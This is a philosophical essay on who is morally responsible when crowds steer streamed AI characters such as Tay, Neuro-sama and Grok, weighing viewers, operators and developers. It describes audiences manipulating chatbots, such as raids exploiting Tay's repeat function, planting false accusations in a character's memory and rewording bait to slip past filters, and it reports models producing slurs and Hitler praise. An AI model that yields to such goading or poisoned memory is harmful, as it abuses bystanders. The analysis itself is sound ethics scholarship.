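Showing that an audience was part of a model's thinking would not settle whether it was part of the agent. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* that what makes up a cognitive system and what makes up an agent are separate questions. They write about people who use AI devices as part of their own thinking. Mari, one of their imagined users, has a severe personality disorder and wears a smart shirt that helps her control her impulses. Another, Reko, gets an app to organise his busy life and gradually finds that it is making his choices for him.

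Telakivi and colleagues find it natural to say that Mari and her shirt together form a moral agent, while Reko is a moral agent whose app hinders him. The shirt gives Mari a capacity that responsible people need, and the app takes one away from Reko. A description of their thinking alone might treat the two cases the same way, since both people are coupled to a device.

In AI Village, this would favour the viewers who solved CAPTCHAs for the agents over those who invented a boom in squirrel merchandise, because the first group added to what the agents could do and the second interfered with it. But drawing the line this way lets an operator claim the audience when things go well and disown it when they don't. Microsoft did something like this with Tay when it told the public that chatting with the bot would improve it, then blamed an attack. Some users had organised against the bot, but they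 reached it through the channel Microsoft had advertised.

Telakivi and colleagues make another distinction that matters more for crowds. Following earlier work by José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold, they separate an extended agent, written A[E], from a collective one, written A+E. In A[E], a person A uses an extender E that has no autonomy, so there is one agent. In A+E, two agents act together. Viewers are autonomous because they decide for themselves whether to type, what to type and when to leave. A model and its audience therefore can't form an extended agent in this sense. If they form a joint agent at all, it is a collective one, and people who join a collective are still answerable for what they do.

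That seems the strongest reason to think the audience isn't part of the agent. It doesn't depend on whether models have minds, and it holds even for the most devoted fans.

One can also argue that agency stays with the human even when memory or reasoning extends into a device, because an agent must be conscious of its actions and experience them as its own, which a notebook cannot do. If Otto committed a crime and remembered it only because he had written it down, it would make sense to punish Otto alone, not Otto and his notebook together.

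For Otto, this keeps agency at the centre of the system. For a streamed character, it moves agency to the edges, because that is where the conscious beings are. If the model isn't conscious, the only agents are the viewers, the operator and anyone else involved. *Tay is you* (Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion about bots by a different argument. It argues that responsibility requires agency and rationality, so it can't be attributed directly to a bot, and someone else must account for what the bot does.

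Anyone who accepts Kenton and colleagues' definition will reject the first premise of the argument from consciousness, because their test doesn't mention experience. The argument also concerns one person with one device. Even if it shows that the notebook isn't to blame, it gives no way to divide blame among several thousand conscious people who each did something slightly different.

Counting the audience as part of the agent may change very little in practice. According to Telakivi and colleagues, Clowes, Smart and Heersmink think that the biggest open questions about responsibility and manipulation stay the same whether a device counts as part of its user or only as an influence. The same seems true of audiences. A viewer who plants a false accusation against a rival streamer in a character's memory tells the same lie whether they are an outsider deceiving the agent or the part of the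 agent that knows the accusation is false. The operator still chose a memory that saves strangers' claims without checking them. The other viewers who cheered the accusation on would each have much less to answer for, whether or not the audience is part of the agent.

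## Can members of a crowd be blamed for what they made a model do together?

A viewer who cheered that accusation on might say they did nothing wrong, because hundreds of messages a minute were going past, the software probably skipped theirs, and the character would have called the rival a thief anyway. Every other viewer who cheered could truthfully say the same. If this excuses each of them, it excuses the whole crowd, even though the accusation damaged the rival's reputation.

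The defence isn't open to a person who told Tay to repeat a slur, or asked Grok to undress a woman in a photograph, because their single request produced a single output that wouldn't exist without it. The defence matters where many people push a model together, for example by voting, cheering or goading a character for months.

### The harmless torturers

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagined a thousand torturers who each have one victim. Each torturer turns a switch on the victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a difference the victim can feel, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. Then the torturers change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

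Hardly anyone would say that the new method makes the torture acceptable. Parfit explained that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. He also gave a simpler case, in which two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed him. This is overdetermination: a result has more causes than it needs, so removing any one of them would not change it. Each killer can say that the man would have died anyway, but it would be absurd to excuse both.

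Bloom and Jordan (2018) applied the case to online shaming in *Are We All ‘Harmless Torturers’ Now?*, and a stream's chat is similar. Suppose 1,000 viewers each send a line egging a character on to mock a woman who has just lost a singing contest, and together the lines turn a mild joke into ten minutes of abuse. By Parfit's principle, each viewer acted wrongly, even though any one line hardly affected the reply.

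A viewer in a crowd of a thousand may be responsible for more than a thousandth of the wrong, because blame isn't a fixed quantity divided among the participants. Parfit describes four people who must all stand on a platform to raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. If any of them stays away, all the miners die, so each rescuer saves a hundred lives with the others' help, not 25. By the same reasoning, if it took four votes to make a model say a slur and exactly four people voted for it, each voter would be responsible for the whole slur.

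Parfit's fuller version of the principle includes a condition about knowledge, which the torturers meet because each knows what the buttons do and believes that enough others will press them. This version doesn't cover a viewer who types a rude joke with no idea that hundreds of others are doing the same.

The principle has trouble determining who belongs to the group. Suppose a motion to make the character say a slur needs 300 votes and gets 500. Parfit's test picks out the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Any 201 of the voters could have blocked the motion, so the test doesn't identify one group. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, asks why someone whose act changes nothing should count as part of the harmful group, and notes that Parfit later admitted his tests excluded the acts he wanted to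 capture. Parfit wrote that "the mistake was mine" in a 1988 draft, *What We Together Do*, by which time he had given up the appeal to joint effects altogether.

### The expected harm of one message

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that people who defend themselves by saying their act made no difference usually ignore the risk that it did. In his example, a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time customers have bought 25. Each customer has only a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order, but each order means 25 more chickens suffer, so the expected harm of buying one chicken is one chicken's suffering.

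Suppose, similarly, that every hundredth hostile message tips a model into an outburst that does 100 units of harm. A viewer who doesn't know how many others are typing has a 1 in 100 chance of making the difference, so

expected harm of one message = 1/100 × 100 = 1

If typing the message gives the viewer less than one unit of enjoyment, they shouldn't send it.

Whether a viewer's message made a difference depends on the size of the whole crowd, not on the viewer's place in the queue. If 167 people type, removing any one of them still leaves one outburst, so all 167 can truthfully say afterwards that they made no difference. If exactly 200 people type, every one of them made a difference, because 199 messages would have caused one outburst instead of two. Nobody can tell beforehand which kind of crowd they are joining, so saying afterwards that the message made no difference is a weak excuse,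 rather like a drunk driver saying that they got home safely.

Kagan allows an exception for people who know that their act will change nothing. A viewer who sees a live tally of 4,000 to 900 with two seconds left in the vote might qualify. Someone typing in an open chat would rarely qualify, because other viewers can see the message and may copy it.

The calculation also depends on how close the crowd is to the tipping point. Budolfson (2018) argues against Kagan's kind of reply in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*. One of his reasons, as the philosopher Richard Chappell describes it in the blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), is that people may know of buffers, such as slack in a supply chain, that make their own chance of tipping the result much lower than the average. A viewer could reasonably make this argument if they know that a moderator checks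 every reply before it goes out. But a viewer who has just watched the previous attempt nearly succeed has reason to think their own chance is higher than average.

Kagan's method has a more awkward problem when the crowd is large. Suppose 10,000 people type, a single outburst does 100 units of harm, and each person gets 0.02 units of amusement. The expected harm per message is 0.01, which is less than the amusement, so by Kagan's method it would be acceptable for a mob to humiliate one woman because enough people enjoyed it. Kagan stipulates that the harm in his cases exceeds the benefit, and he sets aside the separate objection that it is wrong to hurt one person to please many. Anyone who accepts that objection needs something besides expected harm to explain what the mob did wrong.

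### Harms with no tipping point

Julia Nefsky replied to Kagan in 2011 that some harms may have no tipping point. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), an earlier post by Chappell, quotes two of her examples. In the first, everyone in a village takes one fish too many. There may be no sharp line between a fish population that can replenish itself and one that can't, and so no single fish whose removal causes the collapse. In the second, a meter shows only whole kilovolts, and someone raises the voltage a billionth of a volt at a time until the display changes from 0 to 1. Near the boundary, a small disturbance in the machine or the room could have caused the change, so it would be a mistake to attribute it to the last tiny increase.

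Chappell answers that if we hold the disturbance fixed, there is some lowest voltage at which the display would have changed, so one of the increases made the difference, even if it wasn't the latest one. He thinks the fish population gets a little worse with each fish caught, and that only our word "healthy" is vague.

Chappell's answer fits language models unusually well because they typically choose their words partly at random. Suppose 100 jeering messages gradually raise the chance that the next reply contains a slur from 1 percent to 41 percent. The software in effect draws a number between 0 and 100, and the reply contains the slur if the number is below the current chance. If it draws 20, the message that pushed the chance past 20 percent made the difference. Nobody can know the draw in advance, so although no single message turns a safe model into an unsafe one, each adds an average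 of 0.4 percentage points of risk. If the slur does 100 units of harm, that is 0.4 units of expected harm per message. How much a particular message actually raises the risk is much harder to measure.

Nefsky's objection is stronger when the change is slow. If regular viewers goad a character for six months and it gradually becomes crueller, there may be no evening when anyone could have noticed a difference, and no single event whose probability a message raised. Kagan denies that such cases are possible. He argues that if the torture victim is asked at every setting whether they are in pain, the answer is "no" at the start and "yes" at the end, so it must change somewhere, and those two neighbouring settings must feel different. Viewers asked every night whether the character was cruel would likewise change their answer at some point. Nefsky's meter suggests a reply, which is that they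 might change it one night because they were tired and not because of anything in that night's chat.

In *Making a vague difference*, Gunnemyr (2024) judges that Nefsky found serious shortcomings in Kagan's argument but did not show that its conclusion is false. Nefsky isn't trying to excuse the crowd, and argues in a doctoral thesis, *The Morality of Collective Harm*, that a person can help to bring about a result without making a difference to it. If that is right, the viewer's defence fails even when their input made no difference.

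### Taking part

In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz bases accountability on what people intend to take part in. As Nefsky explains his view, someone joins a collective action by acting with a participatory intention, an intention to do their part in a shared project. The action then belongs to everyone who took part, and each is accountable for its consequences, whatever difference they made individually. Kutz's example is a picnic at which one person ruins a flower bed by spreading the blanket on it while a friend is fetching drinks. Kutz writes, from the friend's point of view, "Your fault sticks to me but not with its full force." The friend did nothing wrong but still owes the gardener something, perhaps an apology.

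The picnickers had no reason to expect any damage, but people who follow a link to flood a bot with slurs intend it. On Kutz's view, they are accountable for the result even if the software never selected their messages.

Nefsky objects that someone may not intend to take part in anything. Suppose each torturer gets fifty dollars for turning the dial. One of them works out that a single turn makes no difference to the victim and turns it just for the money. That person does not seem to be trying to contribute to the torture. Similarly, a viewer who is confident that the character will ignore them might join in only to get a laugh from friends.

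This works better for the imaginary torturer than for most people in a raid. Someone who posts the same bait thirty times, rewording it each time, clearly hopes that one version will get through. Their behaviour shows the intention Kutz requires, whatever they say later.

Kutz's account doesn't easily cover harm that comes from many people who share no project. Wieland and van Oeveren propose a wider account, which Nefsky (2023) sets out and criticises in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*. They count a person as a participant if that person and enough others add to whatever underlies the harm, with no intention required. In a chat, that is mostly the hostile text in the model's context. A careless joke that the software picked would therefore make its author a participant, but a malicious message that it skipped might not. That seems the wrong way round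 if the aim is to say who deserves blame. Nefsky's own objection is that adding to what underlies the harm seems to matter morally only if we already assume that the addition helps to cause the harm.

### Whether the crowd itself can be at fault

People blame companies as well as the individuals in them, and they might want to blame a chat in the same way. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit set out what a group needs for such blame to make sense. It must have states that work as beliefs and aims, and be able to act on them. To be responsible, it must also face a choice that matters morally, be able to judge the options, and control which one it takes.

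Simple majority voting can give a group inconsistent judgments even when each member's judgments are consistent. Suppose a fan group votes on whether a rival streamer stole a design, whether theft would justify a raid on the rival's AI character, and whether to carry out the raid. A third of the members accept both premises and want the raid. Another third believe the rival stole the design but don't think theft justifies a raid. The rest think theft would justify a raid but don't believe there was a theft. Two thirds then agree that the rival stole the design and two thirds agree that theft justifies a raid, but two thirds vote against the raid. List and Pettit conclude that a group agent needs some way of settling such conflicts.

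A fast public chat does not meet the conditions for being a group agent. Schwenkenbecher (2014) argues in *The limits of joint duties* that unstructured groups are not agents because they have no established way of making decisions and no identity apart from their members. Twitch Plays Pokémon had a decision rule in its "democracy" mode, but the script only counted commands, and the crowd had no way to form a view about whether an action was right. The 4chan users who went after Tay probably don't qualify either, since nobody could commit the others to a plan or call them off. A fan server with officers, recorded decisions and the power to expel people could meet the conditions, as could a channel's team of moderators.

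Blaming such a server wouldn't settle what its members deserve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes a continuing dispute over whether and how a group's responsibility passes to individuals. If the officers organised a raid while half the members were asleep, the server might owe a public apology, but it would be unfair to blame the sleeping members for the raid.

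Virginia Held argued in 1970 that even an unorganised collection of people can be morally responsible for failing to act. Schmid (2017) defends a similar view in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*. A paper of the same title gives a version of Held's main example, in which strangers in a subway car watch a bully beat a defenceless person. Held's condition is that a reasonable person would find it obvious what the strangers should do and that it would clearly help. If the right action isn't obvious, they may still be at fault for not organising themselves to decide on one. Schmid's condition is that they have practical knowledge of what they should do together.

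After an attack on a train in 2021, the head of the local police said of the passengers, "Collectively, they could have gotten together and done something", though he wasn't sure how many people had been in the car. CounterPunch's *Collective Responsibility and Our Moral Compass* (2021) applied Held's question to the case. Acting together is much harder for viewers of a stream, who see a viewer count and a column of usernames, than for passengers, who can look around to see who might help.

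### Organisers, joiners, jokers and watchers

These theories agree about some members of an audience and disagree about others.

| | By expected harm | By what people do together | By shared intention | By failure to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers | High, because they bring in other people's messages | At fault | At fault | Adds little |
| Knowing joiners | At fault, unless they know the result is already settled | At fault if they expect enough others to join | At fault, even if the software skips them | Adds little |
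| People who joke or test without foreseeing the result | Depends on the risk they had reason to see | Not at fault | Usually not taking part | Possibly, if they stay once the harm is clear |
| Silent watchers | Only for harm they could probably have prevented | Not at fault, unless inaction counts | Not taking part | At fault if the remedy was obvious and likely to work |

The defence is weakest for organisers. If each hostile message adds one unit of expected harm and an organiser brings in 200 people who send one each, the organiser has added 200 units without sending the model anything. Those 200 people remain responsible for their own messages.

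The theories were designed for people who knowingly join in, and the main disagreement is about latecomers. Suppose someone adds a vote for the slur after it has already won. The vote does no expected harm on Kagan's account, apart from any encouragement it gives others. But on Kutz's account the latecomer has still joined in, and most people would probably think worse of them for it.

People who are joking or testing the model are harder to judge because what they can foresee changes during the evening. The viewer who asked Neuro-sama about the Holocaust may not have expected the character to doubt that it happened, but anyone who asked again after the clip spread knew the risk. Testers can also usually choose a less harmful method, such as trying the prompt in private and reporting the result to the operator.

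Luck also matters here. If twenty people type the same bait and the software picks one message, the other nineteen people contributed nothing to the result. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* sets out Joel Feinberg's distinction between contributory and noncontributory fault, which fits this case. All twenty were equally reckless, so they deserve similar criticism, although only the person whose message was picked has a result to apologise for.

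**Silent watchers** could report the stream, object in the chat or leave. They can't do any of this before a single slur is over, but during ten minutes of abuse they have time to act and an obvious way to do it. If the platform steps in after 50 reports, each report has a small chance of stopping the rest of the abuse, so Kagan's reasoning also counts against staying silent. But a watcher may reasonably assume the moderators have noticed, and doing nothing for ten minutes is a much smaller failing than joining in.

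### Anonymity, age and play

Anonymity doesn't change what a viewer did, but it makes people harder to find and may make them bolder. It also lets one person with forty accounts look like a crowd of joiners. That person can't use the joiners' defence, because their forty messages count together. For watchers, anonymity is closer to an excuse, because it is hard to organise strangers when you don't know who they are or how many there are.

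Age matters more. Twitch accepts users from the age of 13, and a 13-year-old may know that a slur is forbidden without understanding what it will do to the person it is aimed at. Under both Parfit's condition about knowledge and Kagan's about foreseeable risk, that child is less to blame. An adult who recruits teenagers for a raid has no such excuse and has taken advantage of their limited understanding. Legal responsibility follows separate rules.

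Many viewers would say that provoking a machine in public is play, and they are often right. Streamers invite it, the character teases viewers back, and if the model feels nothing, insulting it hurts nobody. The journalists who persuaded an AI-run vending machine to give away its stock were doing what its operators had asked for.

Whether viewers can be blamed depends on who else their game affects. When they get Neuro-sama to call Vedal a mosquito, they are playing with someone who set up the game and can end it. But a woman who lost a singing contest never agreed to play, and when viewers get a character to abuse her, it makes no difference to her that they only wanted to see what the machine would say.

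## What do the developer and the operator answer for morally?

The woman who lost the singing contest could also complain to the people who trained the model and put it in front of a crowd. They would probably answer that they didn't write the insults and couldn't have known the model would produce them. Both answers appeal to the usual rule that a person deserves blame for a harm only if they had some control over whether it happened and could have foreseen it. A driver whose brakes fail without warning has no control over the crash, and a host who serves walnuts to a guest can't foresee an allergic reaction if nobody has mentioned the allergy.

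What a developer or operator did before the show matters as much as what they did during it. Someone who falls asleep at the wheel has no control when the car leaves the road, but they had control an hour earlier, when they chose to keep driving. Similarly, ignorance excuses people only if they had no good reason to find out.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines leave nobody to blame. With an ordinary product, the operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the operator, because it tells the operator what the product will do. For example, someone who burns their house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is responsible.

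A learning machine has no such manual. Matthias imagines a lift that adjusts its own program to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting. The operator gave no bad command. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted what the lift would do, because that depended on what it had learned in that building. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold either responsible. He uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases like this, where nobody seems to meet the usual conditions of blame for a harm.

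The argument seems to suit audience steering very well. Matthias writes that the maker's influence over a learning machine shrinks as the influence of its surroundings grows, and that nobody can typically predict what a large number of users will do to it. A live chat is an extreme example of such surroundings. A streamed model's weights may not change during a show, but its context does, which is enough to make its next reply hard to predict.

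But Matthias also relies on the claim that society can't do without learning machines, because simpler ones can't explore planets, control traffic or diagnose cancer where there is no specialist. If a risky machine is the only way to find a tumour, its maker has a good reason to release it. The maker of a cartoon character that takes requests from strangers all night has a much weaker reason, and the operator can switch the character off without depriving anyone of medical care.

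He adds in a footnote that a manufacturer might still be responsible for selling the lifts if the manual doesn't properly warn of their dangers. That exception could cover much of what developers of language models do. If a developer knows that its model becomes abusive after long exposure to hostile messages and doesn't tell its customers, it leaves them unable to judge the risk.

### Predicting the kind of output

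An operator usually can't predict a particular reply, but can often predict that some reply will be of a certain kind. Suppose a character answers three messages a minute around the clock, and one reply in 10,000 contains a slur. In a week it gives 30,240 replies, so

P(at least one slur in a week) = 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^30,240 ≈ 0.95

The operator can't predict which reply will contain a slur or which viewer will prompt it, but should expect one by the weekend. A filter that stops nine slurs in ten lowers the chance of a slur by then to 26 percent, and also limiting the show to three hours a day lowers it to about 4 percent. The operator can therefore make a slur much less likely without choosing the individual replies.

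Matthias anticipated a similar objection and rejected it. He grants that people can predict a learning machine statistically, but says that a statistic doesn't guarantee against errors and so doesn't help settle who is responsible. He is right that the 95 percent doesn't identify anyone as the author of a particular slur, but it is directly relevant to whether the operator should have run the show that way. Someone who sets off fireworks over a dry field isn't excused by not knowing which rocket will start the fire.

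Blame for a foreseeable harm depends on whether the precautions were reasonable given what was at stake. Makers of cars and ladders know that people will get hurt, but that knowledge alone doesn't make them blameworthy. An operator who filtered the output, kept the hours short and stopped the show at the first sign of trouble might deserve little blame for a slur that got through.

Sometimes even the general kind of harm is hard to foresee. When Truth Terminal misspelled a word, traders took it as a sign of fraud and sold the memecoin the bot had been promoting. Anyone running the bot could have expected spelling mistakes, but could hardly have expected one to cut the coin's price by more than half. Matthias's responsibility gap exists in cases like this, but it is much smaller than he describes. It doesn't cover a chatbot that turns racist in front of a crowd of provocateurs, which three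 computer ethicists say was foreseeable by 2016.

### Whether Microsoft should have expected it

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky argue in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (2017) that Microsoft should have been ready for what happened to Tay. They define learning software as software that changes its own program in response to its interactions, and say that whoever releases it to the public takes on an extra burden of care. They write that "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse," because developers who can't know how such software will behave should expect it to surprise them.

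They had already warned in 2008 that designers, buyers, trainers and anyone who deploys such a program share responsibility for avoiding harm, and that not knowing what it will do is itself a lapse. A recent warning had also come from industry, when Google Photos, which Google released in May 2015 and which learned from users how to label pictures, labelled photographs of black people as gorillas.

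Microsoft has a better defence than its critics usually allow. One could fairly say that it took reasonable care, met malice it hadn't met before and admitted its mistake. Besides its filters and stress tests, it ran user studies with a varied group of people, and Xiaoice's good record in China gave it more evidence than most companies have before a launch. Peter Lee, who wrote the apology, accepted "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time".

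Demanding that developers expect the unexpected is also too broad. Any new product might surprise its maker, so if that were enough for blame, developers would be to blame for every release. Miller and colleagues need the narrower claim that Microsoft should have foreseen this kind of failure on this platform.

Good evidence supports the narrower claim. Public Radio Tulsa (2016) reported that chatbots usually come with a list of words they won't repeat, such as "Hitler" or "genocide", and that Tay apparently didn't. Such a list would have been easy to add, even if users had found ways around it. Tay's repeat function was another obvious risk, because some Twitter users would predictably make it repeat offensive statements. Xiaoice's record was reassuring about the technology, but Microsoft was about to release Tay to a different audience.

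The coordinated attack doesn't explain all of Tay's offensive replies either. A reporter for MIT Technology Review teased Tay about failing to say whether it preferred Katy Perry's music to Taylor Swift's, and Tay replied with a crude remark about rape. One reply isn't much evidence, but it suggests that ordinary banter could also prompt offensive replies.

Malice that a company should have expected is a weak excuse. If a cloakroom attendant wanders off and someone steals the coats, the thief is to blame for the theft, but the attendant is also to blame for leaving the coats unguarded. Microsoft accepted something like this in its apology, quoted in The Loop's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), when it said it would bring Tay back only when it could "better anticipate malicious intent".

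Miller and colleagues think people at Microsoft should have monitored Tay for at least the first 24 hours. They say the public would then have seen none of the offensive tweets, and the attackers wouldn't have known whether they were succeeding. For that to work, someone would have had to approve each tweet before it appeared, since watching alone wouldn't keep the public from seeing it. Tay sent about 100 tweets a minute, so at ten seconds a tweet, checking them would have taken about 17 people working without a break, or Microsoft could have made Tay tweet more slowly. As one of the world's largest companies, Microsoft could have done either, though a hobbyist probably couldn't have.

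Miller and colleagues also point to a safer design, used by a social network called Candid. Its software learned from users' posts to score them and hold back the worst, so it could learn about conversation without saying anything in public. Microsoft wanted a bot that talked, so this design wasn't a full substitute, but the company could have used something like it to pursue part of its research goal at much lower risk.

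### Novels, games and chatbots

In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), Voinea, Register and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to think developers and operators answer for less than a novelist does on the grounds that a novelist chooses every word. They compare what creators control in three kinds of fiction.

| | Before release | After release | What creators can learn about the harm |
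|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | The author controls all the content | Almost nothing, short of a new edition | Little about how individual readers respond |
| Video game | Developers set the rules, the story and the limits on players | Developers can patch the game and ban certain strategies | Patterns in players' behaviour, such as harassment |
| Chatbot | The company sets the starting personality and the forbidden topics, and users shape the rest | The company can add safeguards or change the personality at any time | Individual conversations, as they happen |

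Voinea and colleagues conclude that chatbot companies are morally responsible for harms of a broadly foreseeable kind, even if nobody at the company intended them or could have predicted a particular reply. These companies control less of the content than novelists do, but they can see more of what happens and intervene as it happens. Reports of suicides among young men followed Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), whose hero kills himself, but Goethe couldn't rewrite the copies people had already bought. When the company behind the companion app Replika noticed that its chatbots were sexually harassing users, it changed the chatbots.

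Their standard is a duty of care, which people breach by failing to take reasonable steps against a harm that a prudent person would have anticipated. The duty doesn't require a company to prevent every bad outcome, but they say the most responsible course may be to withdraw a chatbot that keeps causing grave harm despite serious efforts to fix it.

Voinea and colleagues write mainly about private conversations that end in self-harm or violence. They argue in part that companies design chatbots to blur fiction and reality, which applies less well to a stream whose viewers enjoy knowing that the character is artificial. The argument about control applies better, because an operator such as Vedal, who often appears on stream beside Neuro-sama, can hear a bad reply as soon as the audience does and mute the character before the next one.

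If a company's responsibility depends on what it can see, the company could reduce that responsibility by choosing not to look. The duty of care avoids this problem if it is judged by what a prudent company would have monitored. An operator that keeps no log of a public show shouldn't be held less responsible because it doesn't know what happened.

### Tracking and tracing

A person can be present and still have little control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) developed an account of control for weapons that select their own targets, which they also meant to apply to other systems such as self-driving cars. They point out that someone whose whole job is to press a button when a light comes on has little control, even though nothing happens without them. The person might lack the information to make a real decision, or might not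 understand what the machine can do.

They propose two conditions that a system must meet to be under meaningful human control:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** it is always possible to trace what the system does back to at least one human involved in its design or operation.

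Tracking clearly fails when a crowd can outweigh the operator. When Grok matched the tone of hateful posts in July 2025, its behaviour followed the reasons of the people who wrote those posts, and xAI's reasons not to publish praise of Hitler had too little effect. xAI was responsible for this failure because the instruction to match the tone came from its own software.

An entertainer's model raises a subtler problem because it is supposed to respond to the crowd. One viewer complained that Neuro-sama's sense of right and wrong was "based upon what would be funny to twitch chat". If that is accurate, the character tracks one of its operator's reasons, amusing people, but misses others, such as not hurting a guest. A system that is very responsive to its audience can therefore still fail the condition.

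Tracing is easier to satisfy in theory, because somebody started every stream. But if that person doesn't know how the model behaves after six hours of heckling, they can be blamed for a slur they were in no position to prevent. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that blaming someone who lacked the relevant kind of control can be morally unfair.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. Similarly, a person with little control over an automated system may take the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company that built it.

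### A channel owner using another company's model

A lone streamer who rents a model from a large company is the most likely "moral crumple zone" in audience steering, meaning the person blamed for failures they had little control over. The streamer's name is on the channel, so complaints go to the streamer first. But the streamer didn't train the model, can't inspect or change its weights, and may find that the company has replaced it with a new version. The company knows far more about the model but may not know that it is being used in front of a live audience.

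Levels, the independent developer behind Infinite Slop, was in roughly this position. 吳 reports that the stream ran on MiniMax's video model H3Max, which another company, fal.ai, had trained further to make it about 50 times faster. At its fastest, it made a 15-second clip in about nine seconds, while the previous clip was playing. If each clip aired as soon as the last one ended, anyone checking it would have had about six seconds to watch 15 seconds of video.

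By keeping a few finished clips in reserve, Levels could have regained the control that seemed lost, though viewers would have waited longer for their requests. Even a lone operator decides how long the delay is, what the persona is like, how messages reach the model, how much it can spend and whether anyone is watching. The streamer is a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for something outside their control, only when none of those decisions could reasonably have prevented the failure.

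| What goes wrong | The channel owner | The model's developer |
|---|---|---|
| A persona designed to be cruel goes too far | Mostly responsible, having chosen the persona | Responsible if the model lacks ordinary safeguards |
| The character turns hateful while nobody is watching | Mostly responsible, having left it unattended | Responsible if it promoted the model for unattended shows |
| The developer changes the model and it becomes abusive | Responsible for reacting slowly | Mostly responsible, especially if it gave no warning |
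| Viewers exploit a weakness that the developer knew about and kept quiet | Responsible for obvious precautions only | Mostly responsible |
| Viewers find a trick that nobody could have expected | Should stop the show and make amends where possible | Should fix the weakness and warn other customers |

In the last row, neither party deserves blame for the first incident, but they do if they let the same trick work again a week later, because by then it is foreseeable.

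Money and skill also affect what counts as reasonable. It would be unfair to expect a teenager with 40 viewers to hire moderators. But a small budget is a poor reason to run an unpredictable character with less care, because someone who can't afford to supervise it for 24 hours a day can run it for two.

### N3on's sleeping double

It is harder to call N3on a crumple zone. His request that viewers not get him jailed while he slept shows, even as a joke, that he had thought of the danger. Asking a crowd to behave is about the weakest precaution available, particularly when troublemakers can learn from the request what to try. If viewers had then steered his double into making a criminal threat, he would have been much like the driver who chose to keep going while tired.

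His control over the project is less clear. The Publish Press' *can a livestreamer be replaced by ai* reports that the stream was a paid partnership with the AI video company Higgsfield, and that N3on properly disclosed this and described the stream as fully AI-generated. That doesn't fit his later statement that it was "not AI". If Higgsfield paid him to show off its product, it helped choose how the product was used, unlike a distant supplier that couldn't know what a customer would do with its tools. It would therefore share responsibility for leaving the stream unattended.

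Viewers may not have been able to steer the stream. Net Influencer's *Streamer N3on Described His 24/7 AI Stream as ‘Innovative’* reports one viewer's claim that it consisted of pre-generated clips that changed every 15 to 30 seconds and didn't react to the chat. Nobody has corroborated this, and neither OpenAI nor Higgsfield has published details of how the stream worked. If the viewer was right, whoever made or approved the clips had nearly full control over the content, and N3on's request to his audience was irrelevant. If the stream did respond live, N3on, Higgsfield and the viewers shared control.

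An outsider can't assign responsibility without knowing which description is true. N3on and Higgsfield could clarify this in a paragraph, and they owe the public that explanation whether or not anything went wrong. Operators who give contradictory accounts of a system make its faults harder to trace, and it would be perverse for them to benefit from the confusion.

Ocho reports that N3on also defended himself by saying, "If I don't do it, someone else is going to do it." This is similar to the viewer's excuse that one more message makes no difference, and it is no more convincing, because another streamer might have stayed awake.

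A separate case involving N3on shows that using AI doesn't by itself create a responsibility gap. *Man Sentenced To Almost Four Years In Prison For Using AI* (Grayson, 2026) describes a Florida man who posed as N3on online and used an AI-generated recording of N3on's voice to convince the organisers of a memecoin project that N3on had agreed to take part. The victims sent about $260,000 in cryptocurrency. The man planned the deception and knew what the recording was for, so he had the control and foresight that blame requires.

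### Whom viewers blame

The public doesn't always assign blame according to who had control. Most of the anger at N3on's stream was about his using AI at all, and it fell mainly on him. But one creator quoted by The Publish Press complained that AI companies seemed to be paying big names millions to promote their tools.

Hu and Freeman (2026), in *Beyond a Conventional Chatbot*, give a fuller picture of what Neuro-sama's fans think. They collected more than 30,000 comments from 331 videos on one fan-run YouTube channel, posted between January 2023 and April 2025. They dropped comments of ten words or fewer, drew a sample of 1,891, set 188 aside as irrelevant and sorted the rest by theme. Three of the themes were worries:

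- 14.22 percent of comments concerned the difficulty of moderating the character live or improving its ethics.
- 9.25 percent concerned emotional harm that the character can cause but can't answer for.
- 7.09 percent concerned bias and toxicity from its training data.

Hu and Freeman counted the worries people raised but not whom they blamed. Their sample also gave extra weight to less popular videos, so the percentages don't show how common each worry is among all viewers. And people who comment on a fan channel are probably fonder of Vedal than, for example, someone the character has insulted.

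In the comments that Hu and Freeman quote, several fans hold Vedal responsible as they would a parent. One says he can't be surprised that the character tried to harm someone "when he's literally never tried to teach her ethics". Another viewer was uncomfortable that Evil, the character's sister persona, kept urging a guest streamer to mix chicken with drugs, since the guest had seemed to be struggling with her mental health. Other fans spread the blame more widely. One says that both Vedal and the chat trained the character to be mean, and another calls the character "a victim of circumstance" after years of applause for being ruthless.

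In these comments, people who see a mind in the character often still hold its creator responsible. Fans who talk about Neuro-sama as a rebellious teenager expect Vedal to bring her up properly, and some want to watch him teach her ethics on stream. The comments can't show whether seeing a mind causes people to blame the creator more, since the fans who like the father-and-daughter story may be the ones who pay most attention to Vedal.

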